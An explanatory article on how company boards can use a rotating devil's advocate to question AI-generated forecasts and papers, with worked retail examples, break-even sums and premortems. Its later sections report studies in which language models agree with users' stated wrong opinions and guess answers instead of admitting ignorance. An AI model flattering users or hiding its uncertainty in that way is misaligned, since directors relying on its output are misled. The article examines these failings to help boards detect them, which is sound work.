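| Rotating director | Has a vote and knows the company | May not understand the model | Most large decisions, with paid help |
| Director with AI expertise | Can question how the model works | Other directors may defer to her | Her own turns, and advice to other holders |
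| Outside adviser | Has skills the board lacks | Has no vote, and the fee may bias the advice | An unfamiliar type of business or model |
| Software | Cheap enough to use on every paper | May repeat the original error | Preparation before the meeting |

Appointing the director with AI expertise as devil's advocate is risky, though she may seem the obvious choice when a proposal depends on a model. Prince reports a warning from David Larcker, who co-wrote *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, that directors tend to defer too much to a narrow expert and may neglect their own duty of care. Making her the devil's advocate increases this danger because, when she raises no objection to the forecast, her colleagues may take her silence as proof that it is sound.

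She may also focus too much on her own subject. Florin Rotar, a technology executive whom Prince interviewed, compares a one-subject specialist to someone with a hammer who sees nails everywhere. On the garden-centre purchase, she might use all five objections on the model and none on the price. It would be better for her to take her turn like everyone else and, between turns, spend an hour or two with whoever holds the role.

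### Paying someone to oppose a deal

In his 2009 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders, quoted in The D&O Diary, Warren Buffett proposed that when a company plans to pay for an acquisition with its own shares, its directors hire a second adviser to argue against the deal. The adviser's fee would be "contingent on the deal not going through". Buffett wrote that bankers tell the board what the target is worth, but in more than fifty years as a director he had never heard them discuss the true value of the shares the company was giving away.

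Suppose the garden-centre chain buys its rival with 20 million new shares at the market price of £3 each. The board pack will list the price as £60 million. If the chain's shares are really worth £4, it is paying £80 million, and even an accurate forecast of the rival's sales can't show that. An adviser who has to find a reason to stop the deal would have good cause to check what the chain's own shares are worth.

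Moneylife's *Warren Buffett on Corporate Governance, Independent Directors and CEOs* describes a variation from Buffett's 2019 letter, in which a company hires one adviser to argue for a deal and another to argue against it, then pays the winner perhaps ten times what the loser gets. Buffett didn't expect companies to adopt the idea. He had never seen a chief executive who was eager for an acquisition bring in a well-informed critic to argue against it, and he included himself in that criticism.

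Both proposals are meant to balance the incentives of advisers who earn their fee when a deal closes. They are opinions from an experienced buyer of companies, who cited no trial of either scheme. The conditional fee also has a drawback, because an adviser who would earn nothing from a good deal has an incentive to make it look bad. The board would know about this bias and could allow for it, but both sets of advisers would then have a financial stake in the board's decision.

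A fee paid only if the board rejects the purchase also has to be larger than a flat fee. If an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance of rejection, a conditional fee of £50,000 is worth the same on average as the flat £10,000 in the garden-centre mandate. An adviser who thinks the deal is sound and certain to pass would ask for more or turn the work down, so several refusals would be some evidence that the deal is sound. Gathering evidence this way is slow and expensive, so the flat fee is probably better for a £60 million purchase. It lets the adviser report that the forecast is sound without losing money, and the devil's advocate, who has a vote, can decide which findings to press.

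The board should hire the adviser itself, whichever fee it chooses. A firm that depends on the chief executive for its next contract isn't a safe choice to argue against the chief executive's deal.

### Software as a challenger

Boards have started to use software for part of this job, mostly before the meeting. Jorgensen (2026), in *AI raises the standard of board oversight*, writes that the Lloyds agent is meant to show directors a wider range of perspectives as they prepare, so it doesn't hold the role of devil's advocate. The article gives no results from Lloyds and appeared on the website of Board Intelligence, which sells a competing product.

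Using AI to test a paper is most useful when directors are already inclined to accept its recommendations. A board that tests only the papers it distrusts will find more reasons to distrust them and let popular proposals through unexamined. Software is cheap enough to use on every paper, whereas a director has time for only a few.

In a case from the Institute of Directors in New Zealand (IoD), a board went further and brought software into the meeting. *The AI director that never cast a vote* (IoD, 2026) retells a talk by Brandon Hutcheson, a technology consultant, about a family-controlled European company. The board had to decide on a €140 million plan to automate the company's two largest plants and what to do with €600 million of reserves.

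For six months the system only recorded meetings and read minutes, reports and directors' private notes. The records showed that on contested items, one director in three had written down doubts without voicing them. Revenue forecasts had been 12% too high on average. Two long-serving executives had written more than 80% of the forward-looking numbers, and the longer someone had served, the less the others challenged their figures.

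The system then monitored every meeting but made no recommendations. It recorded who spoke, how often directors challenged one another and how quickly they agreed, and showed the board the results without naming anyone. Hutcheson said the two most talkative directors' share of the speaking time fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half within four meetings. Contested items took about twice as long to settle, and the board sent two recommendations back for more evidence.

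In the automation debate, the system traced much of the opposition to a single failed project twenty years earlier, which directors had mentioned 17 times in a decade of minutes. But it missed how much the nearby town depended on the plant, its largest employer. A third-generation family director raised this, and the board changed the rollout.

The company is unnamed, the account comes from a consultant in the business, and there was no similar board without the system for comparison. The most encouraging result Hutcheson reported was that the gap between directors' private notes and their spoken views almost disappeared. Hutcheson said this happened because directors had begun to voice their dissent in meetings, but directors who knew that software was reading their notes might also have stopped writing their doubts down.

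The method also carries legal risks. Bob Profusek, a deal lawyer and company director whom Prince interviewed, strongly advises boards not to record meetings, because opponents in a lawsuit could obtain the transcript and directors may speak less freely. A board that follows his advice could still use software to question papers before the meeting, if the company has approved the tool for confidential material.

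IMD's *Three ways artificial intelligence is transforming boards* (2025) suggests that boards assign AI the role of devil's advocate. It describes AI tools as objective and directors as biased, but gives no evidence that the arrangement improves decisions. Hutcheson, who is more cautious, regards people and AI as two unreliable narrators who can check each other. That only works if they are unreliable in different ways.

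### When the challenger repeats the error

Suppose an AI model's recommendations are wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and a challenger normally catches 70% of errors. If the challenger's blind spots are unrelated to the model's, six errors will reach the board. But suppose the challenger relies on the same faulty information as the model in ten of the 20 cases and misses all ten errors. The challenger will also miss three of the other ten, so 13 errors will reach the board. These invented numbers illustrate how a challenger with a good general record can still give a board false comfort.

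If the garden-centre chain's finance team trains a second forecasting model on the same fourteen takeovers, the new model may well predict about 11% again, because the data still includes no rival that sells half its plants online. The two forecasts would then amount to one piece of evidence, even though their agreement would look like confirmation.

A language model may also overlook weak claims when it reviews its own paper. If its training material led it to write that customers usually stay after a takeover, it will probably find the claim plausible when asked to criticise the paper. It can still produce five fluent objections, and the board may not notice that none of them addresses this key claim.

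Using a different supplier's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, and a second model that reads only the board pack has no access to what management left out. It may flag a contradiction between two pages, but it won't reveal that the rival's head buyer is about to leave. Hutcheson's system had access to years of company records and still missed the town, probably because nobody had written much about it in the minutes.

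A human devil's advocate who reads only the board pack has the same limitation, but she can call a supplier or visit one of the rival's shops. A board that wants software to challenge the forecast should give that software information the original model never had, such as sales figures from online plant retailers. This will usually help more than switching to a different AI.

Shared software can also defeat the purpose of rotation. If all seven directors paste the board pack into the same agent and ask for objections, the board will hear much the same list no matter whose turn it is. Each new holder should write down her own doubts before consulting any software.

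### A rota for a board of nine

Suppose the garden-centre board has nine members. The chair has to run the discussion fairly and the chief executive sponsors most proposals, so neither takes a turn. The other seven take turns over six decisions a year, one every two months, so each serves once every fourteen months.

A fixed order needs a few rules:

- Nobody argues against a proposal that he or she sponsored or negotiated, or against a model that he or she championed.
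- A director who sincerely opposes the proposal speaks for herself and swaps her turn.
- The previous holder helps the new one, but has no duty to object.
- If a decision needs particular expertise, the director who has it swaps with whoever is due.

Under these rules, one year for directors A to G might look like this:

| Month | Decision | Original turn | Devil's advocate | Helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
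| January | Buy the rival for £60 million | A | A | G |
| March | Refit twenty shops | B | C, because B proposed the refits | A |
| May | Sign a fifteen-year warehouse lease | C | B | C |
| July | Sell six sites | D | D | B |
| September | Sign a ten-year contract with plant growers | E | F, who once ran a nursery | D |
| November | Close the chain's own nurseries | F | E | F |

G held the role the previous November and will hold it again the following January, after fourteen months. The swaps change the gap between a director's turns to twelve or sixteen months, but everyone still serves once in each cycle. If holding the role takes 20 hours and helping takes five, each director spends 25 hours every fourteen months.

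The helper's main job is to limit the loss of skill. When C takes over in March, A can tell her which analyst gave useful answers and which documents management was slow to produce. The chair should also keep the two least experienced directors apart in the rotation, so that one never has to rely on the other for help.

A helper may also make the job less lonely. INTHEBLACK, an Australian accountancy magazine, quotes the writers Emmerling and Rooders, who advise groups of seven or more to appoint at least two devil's advocates so that the others don't isolate one as a troublemaker. A helper who doesn't have to object is a lighter version of a second devil's advocate. A board could appoint two full devil's advocates for its largest decision of the year, but if it appointed two every time, each director's turn would come every seven months.

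If the board applies the expertise rule too freely, the director who knows most about AI will hold the role for every decision that involves a model. A holder who needs to understand the forecast can get help with it, so that alone isn't enough reason for a swap. In September, F takes over because judging a ten-year contract requires knowing how growers work, which would be hard to learn in three weeks.

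The rota also depends on who the seven are. If one of them is the finance director, who is responsible for most of the company's forecasts, the sponsor rule will exclude him so often that the board may as well leave him off the rota. The remaining six would then each serve once a year.

Many boards will have far fewer than six decisions a year that justify the role. With two a year, seven directors would each wait three and a half years for a turn, and some would leave the board first. Such a board would do better to rotate the role among a pool of three directors, each serving once every eighteen months, and to replace one of them each year. Fewer directors would be learning to question a model at any one time, but those in the pool would have a reasonable chance of remembering how they did it last time.

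## Questioning what the analysis rests on

A director who takes over the role needs questions she can ask about any AI-generated paper, even if she has never examined a model before. When the organisers of an August 2026 forum for board members asked how well participants' boards could challenge an AI-influenced recommendation, many placed their boards somewhere in the middle (Jorgensen, 2026, *Are boards asking the wrong questions about AI?*). No experiment described here tested a list of questions on a real board, but researchers have measured several of the weaknesses that such a list should help a director find.

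The devil's advocate should begin by asking what kind of model produced each important figure, because different kinds need different questions. A company builds a predictive model for one task, such as forecasting a shop's sales, from records it can list. A general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, learned from a huge amount of text that nobody in the company can list. If the finance director can only say that "the platform" produced a figure, she should ask to speak to whoever ran it.

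### When a predictive model made the forecast

The following example is invented. A retailer's management asks the board to approve 40 new shops at £2 million each, or £80 million in total. The case depends on a predictive model's sales forecast for each shop. The devil's advocate meets the analyst and asks these questions in order:

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
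| Which cases did the model learn from? | "The 600 shops we run now. Here is the list, with each town, floor area and opening date." | "It uses all our data." |
| What period do they cover? | "2019 to 2025. Here is the forecast with and without the lockdown months." | "Many years of trading history." |
| What did you leave out? | "Shops that closed, and local competitors, because our records of them were poor." | "Nothing that matters." |
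| How many cases resemble this decision? | "Thirty. Most of the new shops are in small towns, and we have few of those." | "Every shop is different, and the model allows for that." |
| How accurate was it on those cases alone? | "On small-town shops it had not seen, the typical error was 35%. In large towns it was 10%." | "It's 87.5% accurate." |

The devil's advocate asks for the list of cases first because the later answers mean little without it. A phrase like "our shops" might include franchises, airport kiosks or a chain the retailer bought last year, and the list lets her count the cases herself.

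The period the data covers matters because a model can't learn from conditions missing from its data. If every record predates the arrival of a large online competitor, the model has no examples of shops competing with it. But a longer history isn't always better, because sales from fifteen years ago may reflect shopping habits that have disappeared.

Asking what management left out of the analysis often reveals more than asking what it included. Suppose the retailer once had 40 small-town shops and closed ten of them. If the model was trained only on shops that are still open, its data includes no failures, although a quarter of the small-town shops failed. Its forecasts for new small-town shops will probably be too high. The analyst may have had an innocent reason for dropping the closed shops, such as incomplete sales records, and might not mention them unless someone asks.

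### How much of the decision the data covers

Training-data coverage means how well the cases a model learned from resemble the decision in front of the board. In the retailer's case, the devil's advocate can work it out from two lists of addresses:

| | Large towns | Small towns | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shops the model learned from | 570 (95%) | 30 (5%) | 600 |
| Proposed shops | 16 (40%) | 24 (60%) | 40 |
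| Cost of proposed shops | £32 million | £48 million | £80 million |
| Typical forecast error | 10% | 35% | See below |

So £48 million of the spending, or 60%, is based on only 30 of the 600 shops the model learned from, or 5% of the data. A board that hears only the figure of 600 might reasonably find it reassuring.

The definition of a similar case can change the count a great deal. Perhaps only nine of the 30 small-town shops are in ordinary market towns, and the rest are in seaside resorts that fill up every summer. The devil's advocate should write down the two or three features she thinks matter most before she sees any counts. Otherwise, either she or management could choose a definition that gives the number they want. She should also keep the list short, because with enough features no past shop will resemble any new one.

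Poor coverage is a reason to ask how accurate the model has been on the few small-town examples it has, which the groups in the reoffending experiment had no way to do. It doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong, because customers in small towns might respond to prices and floor space much as customers elsewhere do, and the model could then do well with few examples.

### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

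An accuracy figure is useful only if it comes from held-out testing. The analyst sets some shops aside, builds the model from the others, and compares its forecasts for the set-aside shops with their actual sales. Without this step, a model can score well by fitting the quirks of the shops used to build it. The test also loses its value if the team tries fifty versions of the model and keeps whichever does best on the set-aside shops, because the team has then used those shops to choose the model.

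Companies that test AI models guard against the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models from different developers, now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or held-out answers. The precaution does not always change the result. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The firm could make this comparison only because it had kept some questions private.

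The most convincing test of a forecast is usually to build the model without the most recently opened shops, then compare its forecasts for those shops with their actual sales. If the analyst sets aside shops at random instead, the model may forecast a 2021 opening using sales from 2024, which nobody would have had at the time. The board is asking about shops that do not exist yet, so a test on the latest openings is closer to its question.

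A held-out test can still hide a weak group. Suppose the analyst says that the model's typical error is 12.5%, or, less helpfully, that it is "87.5% accurate". "Typical error" here means the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and the forecasts are right on average, about two-thirds of shops will be within that distance of their forecast. To combine the two groups of shops, the analyst squares each group's error, averages the squares according to how many shops are in each group, and takes the square root:

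- For the 600 existing shops: √(0.95 × 10² + 0.05 × 35²) = 12.5%
- For the 40 proposed shops: √(0.40 × 10² + 0.60 × 35²) = 27.8%

The 12.5% figure is correct for the existing shops, but the typical error for the shops the board is about to approve is more than twice as large. For a small-town shop with forecast sales of £3 million, an error of 35% means a range of roughly £1.95 million to £4.05 million, and about a third of such shops would fall outside that range. The same forecast in a large town would have a range of £2.7 million to £3.3 million.

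The 35% is uncertain because it comes from few shops. If the analyst sets aside 120 of the 600 at random, only about six will be in small towns. An error of 35% measured on six shops has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 86%, which is nearly useless. The analyst can narrow this by dividing all 600 shops into five sets and building the model five times, leaving out a different set each time. Every shop then gets a forecast from a version of the model built without it. With all 30 small-town shops in the test, the interval is about 28% to 47%, which is still wide but well above 10%.

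If the analyst says that nobody has calculated accuracy by town size, that may be true, and it is easy to fix, because the calculation takes an afternoon with the forecasts and actual sales in a spreadsheet. It is worrying, though, if the analyst says there is no time to do it before the vote.

### When a general language model wrote the paper

The retailer's board pack also contains a paper on shopping in small towns, which a manager produced with a general language model. According to the paper, small-town customers visit shops 20% more often than customers in large towns, and the expansion looks attractive. Asking which cases this model learned from would get nowhere. The devil's advocate can still find out a good deal about how the manager used it:

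| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which documents did the model have? | "These eleven files, with their dates. It could also search the web." | "It had access to everything." |
| What is its knowledge cutoff? | "April. We searched separately for anything later." | "It's the latest version." |
| Who wrote the prompt, and may I see it? | "I did. Here is the whole conversation, including the drafts we rejected." | "We just asked for an objective view." |
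| Does the answer change if you reverse the question? | "We ran it five times each way. Here are all ten answers." | "It was very clear in its conclusion." |
| Who traced each key figure to a source? | "Priya did. Here are the page numbers, and the two figures she couldn't find." | "The model gave references." |

The documents come first because they show what the analysis could have taken into account. If the model had management's sales plan but not the report on the closed shops, that helps explain why its analysis is optimistic. Even with a complete set of documents, a model can overlook something in them. GDP.pdf tests reasoning over long professional documents, with evidence spread across text, tables, charts and footnotes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks.

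That number is less bad than it sounds, because experts wrote about 13 criteria per document (1,275 for 100 documents). A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would meet all 13 only about a third of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Most of such a paper would be right, but the missing item could be the exclusion clause in a lease, so the devil's advocate should pick the two or three documents that matter most and read them herself.

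A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends. For GPT-6 Astra, it is April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. If the manager used that model in December without a web search or recent documents, the paper would not account for the previous eight months. It might describe a competitor as expanding when the competitor had closed half its shops in August, and nothing in the wording would suggest that the information was old.

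### How often models guess

Evidence from autumn 2026 indicates that how often AI models make things up depends heavily on the model. This matters because tracing figures to their sources takes time, and management may object that modern models seldom invent them. AA-Omniscience v1.1 asks models 3,000 questions in fields that include business and law. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know, rather than the share of all answers that are wrong.

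Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

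A model that guesses more often can also answer more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% means it was wrong on about 5% of all the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, of 48. That implies it was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. The board may prefer the model that gets more figures right if somebody will check every key one, but otherwise the model that leaves more questions unanswered is safer.

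Newer versions of a model don't always guess less often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again to 59% with Astra's successor. Gemini 4 Carbon also guesses more often than Gemini 4 Argon did, despite having more knowledge. "We use the latest version" therefore doesn't answer a question about reliability, and the devil's advocate should ask for the model's exact name and effort setting.

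Models guess partly because of how developers and testers score them. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that a test that rewards right answers without penalising wrong ones gives models, and the labs that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. When the firm launched its own test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. The leading models now do much better.

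These rates probably overstate the risk for a typical board paper. The test uses deliberately hard questions and measures recall, whereas a manager can give a model the relevant documents. The risk is greatest for facts that nobody supplied, such as the size of a local market or the terms of a competitor's lease.

Tracing a figure means opening the source, finding the number and checking that it measures what the paper says it measures. The retailer's 20% might come from a real survey, but one of supermarket customers in another country. A list of references generated by the same model is not enough, because a genuine report may not contain the figure. Instead of tracing all 60 numbers in the paper, the devil's advocate can ask management to mark the five or six that would change the recommendation if they were wrong, then check two of those herself without saying which.

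### Whether the model agreed with whoever asked

Experiments now support much of Kevin Morrell's warning in Board Agenda about the assumptions in a prompt. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. They presented each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, or with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways.

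Every model was more accurate when the prompt stated a correct opinion and less accurate when it stated an incorrect one. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field was the next most harmful, lowering accuracy by 16 points.

The largest drop should be interpreted with some caution. A model that reads "What do we think the answer is?" literally should reply X, because the user has just told it what "we" think. Another version also began with "we think" but asked what the model thought, and it caused a smaller drop. The 16-point drop is probably a better guide to what happens when a manager writes "our advisers believe this expansion will succeed" and asks for comments.

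Some safeguards a manager might try made little difference. Telling the model that its answer was for a very important project, rather than that the user was just curious, changed accuracy by at most four points. Whether users called themselves experts hardly mattered either. Larger models were less swayed by wrong opinions but were no better at correcting their own errors. The simplest remedy is to leave opinions out of the prompt, which the devil's advocate can check by reading the prompt.

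The 14 models all have freely available weights and did not include the strongest commercial ones, which may be harder to sway. The questions also had one-word or one-phrase answers. A board can't look up whether an expansion is attractive, and that leaves more room for a model to lean towards the user. *FramingQA* (2026) comes closer to business use, with questions on law, medicine and finance. It tested nine open models by slanting the wording of each question while keeping the facts the same, and found that a model could be accurate on each version of a question and still be inconsistent between versions.

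How a user phrases the request also matters. *SWAY* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. It is therefore better to start a prompt with "How do sales in small towns compare with sales in large ones?" than with "I'm convinced that small towns are our best opportunity."

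### Reversing the question

The devil's advocate can test for this. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that boards can use, which pairs a question with a version where "yes" means the opposite. For the retailer, the pair might be "Are these shops likely to earn back their cost within five years?" and "Are these shops likely to fail to earn back their cost within five years?" The analyst should put each question to the model in a fresh conversation, with the same documents and no hint of what management wants. If the model answers yes to both, it is agreeing with whichever wording it is given.

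One run of each question isn't enough, because the same model can answer differently from one run to the next. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions that a business analyst might have to answer from spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. If the analyst runs each version of the retailer's question five times and gets five yeses to the first and four to the second, the answer clearly depends on the wording. If every answer to both versions supports the same conclusion, that removes one doubt, but the model could still be wrong every time because the documents are wrong.

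Asking the model to "make the case against these shops" is a different test. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models explicitly told to support or challenge a statement did so very consistently. The model will therefore argue against a good expansion as readily as against a bad one, and the board learns nothing about the expansion from the fact that the model argued against it. A devil's advocate who gets her objections this way has the same problem as the manager who asked for the growth case. She can use the output as a list of things to check, but she shouldn't present it as the model's opinion.

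She may not need to run these tests herself. The analyst can run them in half an hour while she watches, using a tool the company has already approved.

### Which documents to request

The answers to many of these questions are in three kinds of document. A data sheet describes a data set, including where it came from, who collected it, what period it covers and what is missing. A model card is the developer's short description of a model, including its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. A validation report gives the results of tests of the model by someone other than the developer.

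For the retailer's sales forecast, the devil's advocate should first ask for the validation report and check the accuracy by type of shop. If the report gives only one overall figure, she should request the breakdown. Many companies will have none of these documents for a model that two analysts built in a spreadsheet. She can then ask the analysts for two pages that list the 600 shops by type, explain what they left out and give the error on held-out data for each type. A team that knows its model can write that in a day or two.

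Model cards for general language models are less useful to a board. They can't show how well the model summarises the retail market in small towns, because nobody has tested that. They may also be thin, as when the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to its predecessor's card, which *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes. Published test results can also change. OpenAI raised some of Astra's evaluation figures and changed others after the launch, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, so management should keep a dated copy of whatever it relied on. For a paper written with a language model, the full conversation and the list of documents are usually more informative to a director than the model card.

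### When a vendor refuses

Many companies buy their forecasts from suppliers, and a supplier may refuse to say what data its model was trained on. The problem often begins before the board is involved. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for American directors, warns that companies following ordinary purchasing procedures may accept a supplier's accuracy claims without securing the right to audit them, and rarely check where the training data came from. It adds that some problems appear only with data that the supplier's demonstrations didn't include.

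Nada and Andrew Kakabadse, writing in Board Agenda, doubt that "the vendor assured us" will protect a board when regulators or investors ask questions. They argue that vendors test their systems to reduce their own liability, which is different from a board satisfying itself that the system suits the company. Their article offers no data, but the point about incentives is fair, because a vendor can truthfully report 12.5% for all shops and have no reason to mention the 35%.

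The vendor may still have a legitimate reason to refuse, such as a promise to other retailers to keep their sales figures secret or a fear that a competitor will copy its methods. The devil's advocate can therefore ask only how many small-town shops the records include and how accurate the model was on those. If even that is too sensitive, an independent statistician could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and report just those two numbers. A vendor who also refuses this probably either hasn't measured the model's accuracy in small towns or has found that it was poor.

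The retailer can also test the model without seeing inside it. If the vendor built the model entirely from other companies' data, the retailer can send the vendor details of its 30 small-town shops, without their sales, and ask for forecasts as if the shops were new. Comparing the forecasts with actual sales gives a held-out test. Thirty shops are enough to distinguish a typical error of 35% from one of 12.5%, and the work should take about a week. The test is invalid if the vendor has already seen the shops' sales, so the retailer should check what data it has already shared.

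If the vendor refuses the test too, the devil's advocate should report the refusal and ask management to make its case for the 24 small-town shops without the forecast. The other 16 are less of a problem because the retailer can estimate their sales from its own 570 large-town shops.

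## Finding the conditions under which the recommendation fails

The retailer's devil's advocate now knows that 60% of the money depends on 5% of the data, and that the model's typical error in small towns is 35%. Management can accept both facts and still recommend all 40 shops. Neither shows how far sales would have to fall short before the board should vote no.

### From a vague objection to a failure condition

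Suppose she tells the board that the model may be wrong. Management replies that it has tested the model, and the discussion ends there.

Now suppose she says that the 24 small-town shops won't earn what the board requires if they sell 19% less than forecast. She adds that the model's data left out ten small-town shops that closed, and that the closed shops' accounts would show how much the omission matters. Management can check each of these points, and the board learns something even if she is mistaken.

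The second version contains a failure condition, a checkable circumstance in which the recommendation would be wrong. To write one, she names the assumption, finds the value at which the decision would change, judges how likely that value is, and says what would reveal it early.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis finds the value of an assumption at which the decision changes from yes to no. The retailer's management forecasts a profit of £0.50 million a year from each new shop, and the board requires an average of £0.36 million. The calculation fits on one sheet of paper:

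1. Work out the total the board requires. Forty shops at £0.36 million is £14.4 million a year.
2. Choose one assumption to test and keep the others at their forecast values. If the 16 large-town shops earn £0.50 million each, they bring in £8 million.
3. Find what the tested group must earn. The 24 small-town shops have to supply the other £6.4 million, or about £0.267 million each.
4. Compare that with the forecast. It is 47% below £0.50 million, so the plan fails once small-town profits fall more than 47% short.

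She should then change a second assumption, because forecasts from the same model often go wrong together. If the large-town shops fall 10% short, they bring in only £7.2 million. The small-town shops then need £0.30 million each, and the limit drops to 40%. If L and S are the percentage shortfalls in large-town and small-town profits, the plan only just meets the requirement when:

0.4 × L + 0.6 × S = 28%

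The weights are each group's share of the 40 shops, and 28% is the gap between £0.50 million and £0.36 million.

The 47% limit can't be compared directly with the model's 35% error, because the limit is a percentage of profit and the error is a percentage of sales. When sales fall, a shop buys less stock but still pays the same rent, so profit falls by a larger percentage than sales. Suppose each small-town shop has forecast sales of £3 million and loses 25p of profit for every pound of lost sales. Profit would then fall by 47%, or about £233,000, if sales fell by about £933,000. That is 31% of forecast sales, which is within the model's 35% error.

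| What the board is testing | Limit for small-town profit | Limit for small-town sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole plan, large-town shops as forecast | 47% short | 31% short |
| Whole plan, large-town shops 10% short on profit | 40% short | 27% short |
| Small-town shops on their own | 28% short | 19% short |

The last row matters most because the board can approve some of the 40 shops and reject others. At the 47% limit, the small-town shops would earn far less than the board requires, and the large-town shops would make up the difference. A director who saw only the average might approve £48 million of poor investments along with £32 million of good ones.

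She can use the same calculation to decide which objections to drop. The required profit of £0.36 million is 18% of a shop's £2 million cost, and a profit of £0.50 million would still be 18% if the shop cost £2.78 million. Unless construction could cost 39% more than the builders quoted, it isn't worth one of her five objections.

Confirming the sums doesn't require an experiment, but the sums can't show whether she tested the right assumption or how likely a 31% shortfall is.

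### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Management may argue that 24 forecasts are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. That is correct if the errors are independent. Some shops will then sell more than forecast and others less, and the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of shops. With 24 shops, a typical error of 35% per shop becomes 35% ÷ √24, or about 7%, for the average. A 31% shortfall would be more than four times that, which almost never happens by chance.

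Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the forecasts share. If something makes every small-town shop sell 31% less than forecast, average sales across 24 shops will also be 31% below forecast. The devil's advocate should therefore look for anything that could bias all the forecasts in the same direction.

She can start by asking the analyst for the average error in small towns with the plus and minus signs kept, because the 35% shows how widely the errors spread but not whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If the held-out forecasts for the 30 existing shops were right on average, a large bias among similar shops is unlikely, since chance would typically move that average by only about 6%.

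However, those 30 are only the shops that stayed open. Suppose they earn £0.50 million a year each, the same as the forecast for the new shops, and the ten closed shops broke even. The average across all 40 would be £0.375 million, 25% below the forecast. If the closed shops instead lost more than £60,000 a year each, the average for small towns would fall below the required £0.36 million.

The closed shops alone couldn't make the whole plan fail. To bring the average down by 47%, they would have had to lose about £433,000 a year each, and under the cost assumptions above, a shop with no customers would lose only £250,000. For the plan to fail, the forecasts would have to share a second error. For example, if most of the existing small-town shops are in seaside resorts and the new ones are in market towns, all 24 forecasts may include summer visitors who will never come.

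The devil's advocate still has to judge how likely such an error is, and people tend to be too sure of such judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence, which two minutes of training significantly reduced. Directors may differ from security officials, but the training is short enough to be worth trying. She should also give her estimate as a number, because one director may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%.

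### Opening eight shops first

The retailer can test for a shared bias by opening eight small-town shops along with the 16 large-town ones and delaying the other 16 small-town shops for a year. Over eight shops, independent errors average out to about 12%, so a much larger shortfall would suggest that the forecasts share a bias.

The board could agree beforehand to stop if the eight shops together sell at least 19% less than forecast, the point at which small-town shops no longer earn what the board requires. If the forecasts are right on average, bad luck would still trigger this rule about 7% of the time. If small-town shops really sell 31% less than forecast, good luck would keep the rule from triggering about 16% of the time.

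The analyst should choose the eight sites at random. Otherwise management will start with the best ones, and the board will learn little about the rest. The board should also compare the shops' results with a forecast for their first year, because new shops often take time to build up trade.

Management will probably object that the delay costs £8 million, a year's forecast profit from 16 shops. But the retailer also keeps £32 million for another year. If it can earn the board's required return on that money elsewhere, the delay costs only the profit above that return, £0.14 million a shop or £2.24 million in total.

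Suppose, on the other hand, that small-town shops would actually earn £0.267 million each. By not opening the last 16, the retailer would avoid falling short of its requirement by about £1.5 million a year, or £15 million over ten years. The test is then worth its cost if the chance of earnings this low is above about 13%. That threshold rises to about 22% after allowing for the two ways the test can mislead, and it would rise further if a competitor might take the best sites. If the devil's advocate thinks the chance is only 5%, she should drop the proposal.

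Her written failure condition might read:

> The plan assumes that small-town shops will sell what the model forecasts. If they sell 19% less, they will not earn the profit we require, and if they sell 31% less, the whole plan will miss it. I put the chance of a 19% shortfall at one in three, because the model's data leaves out ten shops that closed. Checking the closed shops' accounts would show us part of the problem before we vote, and opening eight shops first would show us most of the rest within a year.

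### The premortem

Break-even analysis can only test assumptions someone has thought of. In a premortem, a group imagines that a decision has failed and writes down why, which may reveal assumptions nobody has questioned.

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise that begins once everyone knows the plan. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each person spends the next few minutes privately writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. The leader then asks each person in turn for one reason, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

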